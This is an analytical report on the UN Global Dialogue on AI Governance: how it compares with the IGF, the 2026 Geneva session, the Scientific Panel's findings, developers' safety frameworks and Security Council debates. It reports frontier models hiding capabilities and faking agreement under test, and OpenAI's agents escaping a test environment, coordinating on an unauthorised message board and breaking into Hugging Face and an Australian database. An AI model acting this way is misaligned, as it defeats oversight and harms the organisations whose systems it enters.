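Neither the AI Dialogue nor the IGF can check what anyone does or penalise a broken commitment, but they differ in who runs them, what they produce and how long they are likely to last. Some of these differences could make the AI Dialogue more influential than the IGF, and others could make it less so.

### Two designs

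| Feature | IGF | AI Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Permanent since December 2025 | Two sessions, in 2026 and 2027 |
| Who sets the agenda | A 40-member advisory group from four sectors | Two ambassadors, after consultations |
| Companies and civil society | Propose and run their own workshops | Speak in discussions, comment on texts that governments agree |
| Outputs | Messages and reports, no negotiated text | A co-chairs' summary, then "common understandings" in 2027 |
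| Scientific input | No standing panel | An annual report by the Scientific Panel |
| Secretariat | A small standing office in Geneva | ITU and UNESCO in 2026, a UN technology office in 2027 |
| Money | A voluntary trust fund, which spent $1.9 million in 2025 | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
| Local networks | More than 170 national, regional and youth forums | None of its own |
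| Next review | 2035 | September 2027 |

The Scientific Panel is the difference most likely to help. It gives every delegation to the AI Dialogue the same assessment of the evidence, which officials who lack specialists at home can take back to their ministries. The AI Dialogue also has a closer link to a body with some authority, because governments will pass their common understandings to the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, whereas nobody has to respond to the messages that IGF organisers publish. But the Assembly can't regulate AI developers, so a government, regulator or company would still have to act on the understandings.

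The AI Dialogue's most serious disadvantage is its lack of local forums. The people behind the IGF's most plausible successes worked on one practical problem for years, often through regional meetings or a dynamic coalition. The AI Dialogue meets for two days a year, and its co-chairs and secretariat change between the first session and the second. In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) recommended building on the IGF's local forums and working groups instead of starting again, a proposal that would also cost little. Two of the three work for the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, campaign groups, investors and academics.

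The two ambassadors who set the agenda can settle on a few subjects more easily than a committee with hundreds of sessions to schedule, but they can also drop a difficult subject more easily. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, notes that the first co-chairs had to deliberate carefully even over how to group the topics, to keep all governments on board. Outside organisations could propose side events and, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*, apply to co-chair a thematic discussion.

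The General Assembly will review the AI Dialogue 14 months after it first met. The review gives dissatisfied governments something to bargain over, as the IGF's expiry dates did until 2025. But it may come too early to show comparable results, because the changes that supporters credit to the IGF took at least four years.

### Preparing for Geneva

The first co-chairs were the UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. They began consultations in January 2026 and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

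In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) add that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share. The consultation therefore reached well beyond the countries that build frontier AI. But the groups most concerned about safety will be able to comment on the common understandings but not approve them.

Practical arrangements came late. Less than a week before the session, Pielemeier and colleagues wrote that organisers had published a skeleton agenda only the previous month and had only recently told groups whether they could hold side events. Such late notice is hardest on small organisations that have to travel far and apply for visas.

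The co-chairs arranged the discussions around four themes:

- the opportunities and wider implications of AI
- gaps between countries in capacity, access and digital infrastructure
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the first two themes in the same two-hour slot, so a delegation with one expert had to choose between them.

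The plenary format left little time for debate and made it difficult for officials to explore ideas as freely as supporters say they can at the IGF. Ministers had three minutes each and heads of state five, after which their microphones switched off automatically. Uruguay's representative, who spoke for the G77 and China, ran out of time during the last of the group's four priorities. On the first morning, five people spoke from the floor after the governments had finished and before a panel discussion.

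### Who came, and who stayed away

Accounts of attendance differ. The co-chairs' summary reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk! puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, also gives over 4,200 people, but from more than 170 countries. The higher figures may refer to registrations, since the UN's technology envoy told delegates at the opening that more than 4,000 people had registered, according to the United Nations transcript *Setting the Scene*.

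The United States sent working-level officials. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science and technology office, spoke about widespread AI adoption and economic growth. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026), a set of notes by an attendee, records her argument that governments should treat industry as a full partner because companies often understand AI development better than governments do. No senior American official spoke, though Aneja and Gupta overstate the point when they criticise "the absence of the United States".

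US policy explains the low profile. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the head of Strickland's office, told a summit in New Delhi in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." A State Department official was slightly more open before Geneva, opposing global standards but seeing some value in coordination on harms, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

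China sent its minister of industry and information technology, who called the UN the primary channel for global AI governance. The minister proposed that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, that developers share open-source models, and that governments build governance frameworks by broad consensus. The minister acknowledged "unforeseen risk and challenges" but did not mention frontier AI or loss of control. China's ambassador in Geneva also spoke that day about bridging AI divides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026).

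Both governments were putting more effort into groups of their own. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a pro-growth statement on AI opportunities. In July, days after the Geneva session, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a meeting later that month noted that the agreement had few high-level signatories and no Western ones.

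It is harder to establish which frontier developers stayed away. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a human rights group that works on video and AI, complained that "some major frontier developers" were absent. Neither she nor *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026), which quotes her, names them. Microsoft took part, and its president, Brad Smith, said that AI had raced ahead while governance had fallen behind. He called for cooperation among governments, companies and civil society. Business groups concentrated on adoption, infrastructure and skills in their *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (AfICTA, 2026).

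The developers did take part in other international meetings. In June, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI joined the leaders of the G7 countries at their summit in France. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also belong to the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU helped launch on 2 July with several heads of state. The commission first met in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the AI Dialogue ended, and chose to focus on the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. As with Facebook and the Christchurch Call, companies seem most willing to send senior people to meetings where those people will meet national leaders.

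### The Scientific Panel's first report

The Scientific Panel's members wrote their preliminary report in about six weeks. It covers seven subjects: technical progress, uses in society, the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, culture and child safety, and the management of AI.

Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, told delegates that it had found no sign of a slowdown in frontier AI and no known technical way to guarantee that AI would follow human instructions, norms or laws. In tests, frontier models had recognised that they were being tested, hidden their capabilities or pretended to agree with the tester. This makes test results less reliable, so a regulator could approve a model that behaves differently in use.

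Other members said that safety verification depends on developers' goodwill and what they choose to reveal, because rigorous third-party auditing is lacking. In some studies, attacks on AI coding agents succeeded up to 84% of the time. According to the report, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind.

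The panel also found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. An agreement on frontier AI that excluded both countries would therefore leave out most of the hardware used to build it.

The report also covers more immediate problems. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which up to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis". The evidence on jobs was mixed. Employment had fallen in relative terms among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, but Danish research had so far found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

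Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, described the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The panel worked by consensus and demanded the most evidence for the most contested claims. This makes the report harder to dismiss as alarmist, but the report may also understate dangers that are new or have not yet occurred. The co-chairs said that recommending policies would have politicised the panel's work. Aneja and Gupta criticised the report for rarely identifying which companies and governments are responsible for the harms it describes.

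Governments drew different priorities from the same report. The G77 said that it confirmed developing countries' concerns about concentration and described AI as "first and foremost a development issue". Spain's minister pointed to cyber, biological and democratic risks and to a "very narrow window of opportunity" for action. The report covers seven subjects, and both readings of it were accurate. The breadth of the panel's work helps explain why so many governments welcomed it, but also lets each government choose the findings that suit its existing policy.

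### What speakers said about safety and control

UN Secretary-General António Guterres put safety first among his four priorities. He called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He did not say who should write the baselines or what should happen if a developer failed to meet them.

Guterres's proposals on other subjects were more specific. He proposed a child safety pledge under which companies would test any system that children can reach, prevent it from generating sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to human support. He also promised recommendations for a global fund for AI in developing countries, and said that more than 20 governments had nominated centres for a capacity-building network. Governments and companies could join all three without deciding whether to limit frontier AI.

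Few governments spoke about losing control of AI that morning. Georgia's president called for preventing "existential risks". Eswatini's prime minister said AI systems must not determine their own growth outside clear human authority, and wanted rules that people could audit. Luxembourg's prime minister said governments should be ready to adopt binding rules where voluntary principles fall short. Most of the 29 speakers gave more time to access, skills, languages and their own national strategies.

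The most practical safety proposal came from a group of states that China helped found to focus on capacity-building. Speaking for the group, Zambia's ambassador asked the AI Dialogue to promote a framework for safety cooperation and the sharing of risk assessment tools and test data. Cambodia's minister suggested exchanging information about new AI capabilities and about incidents. A government can gain from such exchanges without giving up much, but developers hold much of the data it would need.

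Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher on the panel that followed, gave an example of why shared test methods matter. His team had turned agreed ethical principles into questions for language models, which answered about 98% of them well. When the team asked each question in 100 different ways, the score fell to 58%. A regulator who saw only the first result would trust the models far too much.

Speakers were more direct on the second day. Richardson reports that several leaders warned that companies were moving toward self-improving AI with less human control, and argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds. These notes are second-hand, so they show that the subject came up but are less reliable about who said what.

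### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. They observed "four areas of emerging convergence", as quoted in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The table paraphrases these areas and shows which of the four themes each most resembles.

| Area of convergence | Closest theme in Geneva |
|---|---|
| AI has great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access | Opportunities and implications |
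| Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills require investment and cooperation | Bridging divides |
| Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system | Human rights and oversight |
| No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to convene them | None, though it draws on all four |

Safe, secure and trustworthy AI had its own theme in Geneva but did not become one of the co-chairs' four areas of convergence. Those areas mention risks and harms, but not frontier AI, testing before release or loss of control. Most non-governmental groups had put safety first in the consultations, so the co-chairs' list is closer to governments' priorities.

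The summary records what the co-chairs heard, and governments did not negotiate it. Nobody has to carry it out, and its areas of convergence include no tasks for particular bodies. The co-chairs also acknowledged that governments still disagreed over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The summary resembles the messages that IGF organisers publish after each meeting. It covers a smaller event, but it could have more weight because two ambassadors wrote it for the governments that will negotiate in 2027.

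### How observers judged the session

Konstantinos Komaitis, who spent almost ten years at the Internet Society, thinks AI lacks the shared aim that made internet governance possible. The internet's architects wanted networks to connect regardless of geography, ownership or politics. Governments fought over censorship and surveillance, but within that common project. In Geneva, by contrast, participants agreed that AI needed governance but not on whether governance should speed AI up, constrain it or share it more widely.

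The difference he describes is real. A network that can't connect to others is worth little, so its owner has a good reason to follow common standards. An AI developer can make money from a powerful model whether or not its rivals use the same safety tests. But the internet's shared aim was older than the IGF, and engineers pursued it mainly in technical bodies. That aim did not settle who should oversee the naming system or stop governments from shutting networks down. The lack of a shared aim therefore better explains why AI is hard to govern than why the AI Dialogue would do worse than the IGF.

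Komaitis also objected that governments made the decisions while companies and civil society were only consulted. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) heard similar complaints on 8 July, when it and other groups brought 180 people together in Geneva. GNI's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that participants in the breakout groups found it unclear how their contributions shaped outcomes. They asked for agreed red lines and for obligations on developers to keep their systems controllable. Only 17 of the 180 people came from industry, so the companies that would bear these obligations had little voice in the discussion.

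Before the session, Pielemeier and colleagues had drawn lessons from WSIS, the summit that created the IGF. They thought it had succeeded by including many kinds of participants, linking digital policy to development and avoiding a global treaty, but had produced too little action and accountability. They wanted the AI Dialogue to gather ambitious commitments from every sector and track progress openly. These lessons are difficult to combine because WSIS avoided conflict partly by requiring little of participants, and governments and companies may be less willing to join a forum that publishes which promises they have broken.

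The EJIL: Talk! article looked for common ground in the written statements. It found that the statement of the G77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and that those of Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights explicitly. Uruguay included them in its own statement but not in the one it delivered for the G77, which suggests how much a large group has to leave out to agree. The article concluded that access to AI was the theme most likely to lead to commitments.

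The IGF's record supports this conclusion, since its most plausible successes, internet exchange points and community networks, also concerned access. Starting with access is less useful for managing severe risks, because a country can gain computing power and skills without any developer changing how it tests or releases a model.

In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the AI Dialogue produce a framework for evaluating frontier AI, with common tests, shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency requirements. The summary's four areas of convergence include none of these. After the summary came out, the Center's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argued that universal membership gives the forum legitimacy but makes it hard to move beyond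 the "lowest common denominator". The summary fits that judgement, since all four areas are general enough for nearly any government to accept.

Aneja and Gupta went further, calling for mandatory disclosures, enforceable red lines and permanent regional hubs. The first two would have to come from national law or a treaty. Regional hubs are more realistic and would help make up for the AI Dialogue's lack of local forums. Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) announced recommendations that civil society coalitions published for the second session.

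Experts at the July meeting described by Tanner and colleagues were mildly positive about the Geneva session, though some found the discussion abstract. One thought the UN could at best coordinate existing institutions without creating new frameworks. None of these assessments identifies a government or company that changed its conduct because of the session, but five months is too short for that to count heavily against it.

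### The IGF's Policy Network on AI

The IGF had its own group on AI governance, the Policy Network on AI, before the AI Dialogue existed. The group began work in 2023, and volunteers from several stakeholder groups wrote reports for the annual meetings in Kyoto and Riyadh. The first report covered the compatibility of governance approaches, racial and gender bias, and the environment. The second covered compatibility and the environment again, along with legal liability and labor. Neither report focused mainly on frontier risk management.

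No known government or company decision cites these reports the way Brazil's telecoms regulator cited the community networks manual. The AI Dialogue's agenda includes the compatibility of governance approaches, but this is weak evidence of the network's influence, because G7 ministers had endorsed an action plan on compatible tools for trustworthy AI in April 2023, about six months before the network published its first report.

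The AI Dialogue could give the network's work a larger audience. In Geneva, Kenya's cabinet secretary said the Dialogue should bring together discussions from other processes, including the IGF. But the co-chairs don't have to consider the network's reports. A report for everyone interested in AI is also easier to ignore than a manual that solves a regulator's specific problem.

### The New York session

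The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies takes over from the ITU and UNESCO as coordinator for the second session, on 3 and 4 May 2027. The President of the General Assembly appointed the new co-chairs on 16 October 2026, which gave them about six and a half months to prepare. Their predecessors spent about six months on consultations and had no text to negotiate.

The four areas in the summary are an obvious starting point for the common understandings. Governments could probably agree on child safety or capacity-building without conceding much, but frontier AI will be harder. If the co-chairs seek consensus, a government that rejects global governance can hold out for weaker wording, and the others may settle for a phrase as vague as "enhanced cooperation". If governments named frontier AI in the text and asked a particular body to act by a set date, they would go well beyond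 what the Geneva session produced.

The Scientific Panel has started to publish shorter briefs in addition to its annual reports. Planned subjects include the environment, child safety and how well different governance instruments work. The brief on governance instruments could help negotiators who want to know which rules have changed developers' conduct. None of the three is specifically about loss of control.

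Guterres, who promoted the AI Dialogue for years, will leave office when his term ends on 31 December 2026, before the New York session. Switzerland will host a separate AI summit in Geneva from 21 June 2027, seven weeks after that session, so governments and companies that want to announce commitments will have another place to do it.

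## Who decides how frontier AI risks are managed, and where a UN dialogue could enter

Developers of frontier AI decide how to test a new model, how much risk to accept, which safeguards to add, what to disclose when something goes wrong and whether to release the model. A few governments can overrule them, and the United States and China have the most direct authority because most of these companies are based there. The common understandings due in New York in May 2027 can reduce severe risks only by changing what at least one of these companies or governments does.

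| Decision | Who usually takes it | Who else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| How to test a model's capabilities | The developer | Government testing institutes, if the developer gives them access |
| What level of risk is too high | The developer, in its own safety framework | The EU, which sets criteria for frameworks |
| Which safeguards to add | The developer | Regulators, and governments as customers |
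| Whether to report an incident | The developer | The EU and California, which require some reports |
| Whether to delay or withdraw a model | The developer | The US government, through export controls |

Several AI companies have delayed or restricted a model after their own evaluations, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance arrangements. But the same companies define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results.

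Outside pressure can also push a company to loosen its safeguards. Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, said that when OpenAI's agents broke into his company's systems in July, it defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted (Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026)).

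### What moved developers in 2025 and 2026

The fastest intervention came from the US Commerce Department. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

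Ten days before the Commerce Department acted, President Trump signed an executive order stating that it created no licensing requirement. The order set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Officials choose the models through a classified process. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not mention testing and puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. The government's own AI testing centre has separate agreements with five developers, and it is unclear whether these will be linked to the new framework.

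The export controls are the clearest recent case of an outside body changing what a frontier developer released. After the government imposed them, the company withdrew its models. Whether this made the public safer is much harder to judge, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

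European and Californian rules work more slowly and mainly affect what companies write down. The EU AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks". A company can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, but the delay matters less for frontier developers because that category covers sensitive uses such as hiring.

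California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

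The United States and China have also started talking directly. Xi Jinping met Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026 and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. The US announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). A channel for incidents is useful to both sides, but it does not require any developer to test more or wait longer before release.

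### The promises made in Seoul

Companies made their main international promises on severe risks at a summit in South Korea in May 2024. Twenty companies have signed the text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to assess their models' risks, set thresholds for risks they would consider intolerable, and publish a safety framework. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases.

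Eight of the 20 companies had not published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They included MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, the only Chinese signatories the paper names. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research group that tests AI models, adds Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. It also includes IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices. The other 12 companies had kept this part of the promise.

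Publishing a framework is the easiest part to check. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring company (Anthropic) | 34% |
| Median company | 18% |
| Lowest-scoring company (Cohere) | 8% |
| A company that matched the best rival on every criterion | 54% |

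The last figure is the most useful, because it doesn't depend on whether AI companies should already be as careful as nuclear operators. A company could score three times the median by copying what its competitors had already promised. Scores were especially low on the decisions that matter most for severe risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. For loss of control, companies typically described open research questions instead of safeguards.

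The scores are limited because SaferAI's researchers applied a standard that SaferAI itself had proposed. They also scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, which may be more or less careful than the frameworks require. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commission outside reviews.

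Some companies have also weakened their commitments. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments less specific or less demanding without a clear justification. In February 2026 Anthropic, whose framework had scored highest, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A company can revise a voluntary framework at any time, so one that scores well one year may score lower the next.

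Competition probably explains part of this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when one developer lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. Under several frameworks, companies measure risk relative to competitors' models. If a rival has already released a dangerous model, a company can reason that its own adds little risk and release it too. The industry then becomes less careful through decisions that may each look reasonable to the company making them.

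### What the Security Council heard

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency that month, invited Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, and the heads of three companies. The table combines accounts from Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

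| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Scientific Panel | Licensing of frontier AI; a common definition of AI incidents and shared reporting; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; common tests; notification of serious incidents |
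| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger standards for disclosing incidents; mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents did; more open-source AI |

All four wanted better information about incidents. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached real outside systems during similar tests.

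The speakers differed more on competition. Developers say they can't slow down because their rivals won't. Bengio told the Council that the race was a choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." If each company prefers restraint as long as the others hold back (an assurance game), Amodei's request for verification is the right remedy. If each would gain by racing even when the others stopped, verification would have to be combined with a penalty for racing. We can't infer which situation they are in from his request, because a company that planned to race could ask for the same thing.

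Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. That rule would be demanding if someone outside the company judged the evidence. Both executives had commercial reasons to want common standards, which would apply to competitors and might be harder for smaller firms to meet. Those reasons do not make the standards a bad idea, but governments would need advice from other people on how to write them.

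### The Manchester Compact

Two months later, Britain offered another place to negotiate. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that the UK would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
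- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham hopes leaders will sign the compact in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The first three aims cover testing, disclosure and control more directly than the four areas of convergence in the AI Dialogue's summary do. But the announcement doesn't specify what would happen to a developer that refused an independent check.

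Britain plans to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). This could support critics who say international talks displace regulation, but the government may have other reasons to wait, such as wanting to avoid rules that differ from its partners'. If the G20 fails to agree and Britain still has no law in 2028, the critics will have a much stronger case.

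### Why they did not go to the AI Dialogue

The simplest reason is that the Security Council can meet whenever its members want to, while the AI Dialogue met in July, will not meet again until May, and has no standing body that could act on a request in between. World leaders also gather in New York in September. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that 128 of 194 speakers in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier.

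The audience was also more senior, and senior audiences tend to attract chief executives. France's foreign minister chaired the Council meeting, Britain's foreign secretary attended, and the White House sent its science and technology chief, Michael Kratsios, instead of the adviser who had spoken in Geneva.

The subject also fits the Council better in some respects. The General Assembly limited the AI Dialogue to non-military uses, so an agreement on biological weapons would sit awkwardly there. The Council deals with threats to peace, and France argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The Council can also bind UN members, which the Dialogue can't. This power is little use on frontier AI as long as the United States and China disagree, because either can veto a resolution. The September meeting was a briefing, so it drew attention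 to the speakers but didn't produce a decision.

Bengio had another reason to speak at the Council, which is that he could call for licensing there, whereas the Scientific Panel's reports are not allowed to recommend policy. A scientist who thinks the danger is imminent can reasonably say so, but governments that oppose licensing may now find it easier to dismiss the panel's findings as advocacy.

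The speakers accepted an invitation to a more powerful body at a time of unusual interest, which does not mean they rejected the AI Dialogue. But if the co-chairs want developers to bring the same requests to New York, they will probably need ministers there who can respond.

### The US objection and China's support

The United States objects to UN authority over AI but takes part in UN discussions. At the Council's previous AI meeting, in September 2025, Kratsios rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" (Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A year later he warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", but he supported cooperation to share best practices. Sharing best practices is already a function of the AI Dialogue, so the US position leaves some room for the Dialogue.

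*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the US administration's reasoning. The administration's AI plan describes many international efforts as favouring "burdensome regulations", promoting values unlike America's and being open to Chinese influence. Washington would prefer other countries to adopt American technology and, with it, American standards.

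This resembles the US position on the internet's naming system in 2005. Most of the computing power and many of the leading developers are already in the United States, so a UN agreement would give other governments a say in something Washington largely controls. American officials can fairly reply that countries without frontier developers could vote for limits that would not burden them. Those countries can reply that an accident would harm them. Australia, for example, had no part in deciding how OpenAI tested the agent that entered an Australian government health database in June 2026.

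China takes the opposite position. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Council against "digital hegemony" and called AI a shared asset for humanity. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that he also wanted technology companies to accept public regulation. According to Hürriyet Daily News, he called for stronger rules, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation.

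China has good reasons to prefer the UN. Many developing countries in the UN share its interest in access to technology, and limits that applied to every country would also constrain the United States, which leads in AI. China also risks little by supporting global governance while the United States blocks it, so its conduct is better evidence of what it would accept than its statements are. Beijing regulates algorithms and training data at home, but the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published the frameworks they promised. Beijing's support for international rules would be more convincing if it pressed those companies to publish them.

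Other governments that accept a UN role disagree about its form. France wants countries to write rules together within the UN. According to Shang and Tan's report for China's state news agency, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), Russia's delegate said that each state should decide how to keep AI under human control and that any dialogue should be between governments. Russia's version would give much less of a voice to developers and outside scientists, who know most about how frontier models behave.

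### Four routes for the AI Dialogue

The AI Dialogue has no powers of its own, but it could plausibly influence frontier risk management in four ways, each with a rough precedent at the IGF.

| Route | Kind of problem | Nearest IGF precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A shared definition of AI incidents | Coordination, but honest reporting requires restraint | Work on computer security incident teams |
| Common evidence from the Scientific Panel | Mostly coordination | The community networks manual |
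| Help for states that cannot test models | Mostly coordination | Internet exchange points in Africa |
| Pressure on bodies that can bind | Restraint | The end of US oversight of the naming system |

Incident totals from different companies and countries mean little without a shared definition of an incident. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. One regulator might record them as a single incident, another might count every system the agents entered, and a third might record nothing because nobody was physically hurt. Agreeing on a definition is a coordination problem, because a government gains by counting what others count and loses little by changing its reporting form.

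Governments could endorse a definition in New York or ask a particular organisation to draft one. The EU, California and the new US–China channel could all use it. The IGF's best practice forum on computer security incident response teams did similar work, but it is not among the IGF's best-documented successes. The Dialogue has a better chance now because Bengio, Altman and Amodei have all asked for common reporting.

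Getting companies to report is harder. A developer that discloses every escape from a test will look more dangerous than a rival that hides its own, and may face lawsuits. The News International reported that Australia learned of the intrusion into its database only months later. A common definition would help Australia know what to ask for, but it would need a law or contract to make the company disclose an intrusion.

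**Common evidence.** The Scientific Panel works faster than its yearly reports suggest. In September it published a brief on how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their testing environment in July, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and attacked Hugging Face. The panel had announced three other subjects in the summer, so it can respond to events. Bengio then briefed the Security Council, which took the evidence well beyond the AI Dialogue.

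Brazil's regulator found the IGF's community networks manual useful because it dealt with a decision the regulator had to make. The panel could also help by explaining which tests detect deception or how to tell whether a safety framework commits a company to anything. Unlike the manual, the panel's reports can't include recommendations. The panel can give every government the same account of the danger, but because it has no right to inspect developers' models, it can't assure one developer that another has held back.

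**Help with testing.** Few governments can examine a frontier model themselves. Oweke writes in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that a network of AI safety institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit covers only ten countries and the EU. ABC News reported that even the American testing centre receives only about $10 million a year, one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

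Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries. In July a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool evaluation tools and test data. The AI Dialogue could match countries with these offers and help them use compatible methods, so that results from Nairobi and London can be compared. It could do this even if the United States and China don't agree on who should govern AI.

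African internet exchanges are an encouraging precedent, but money, training and equipment probably did more for them than discussion did. A workshop in New York will not give a ministry the engineers and computing power to test models. Even a ministry that has both may see a model only after its release, because developers choose who gets early access. The ministry could still warn local users or refuse to buy the model, but a small market has little influence over a company's release date.

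**Pressure on bodies that can make binding rules.** The last route deals with the restraint problem directly. The AI Dialogue's conclusions will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact. Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, notes that governments could use that review to start work on an international legal instrument.

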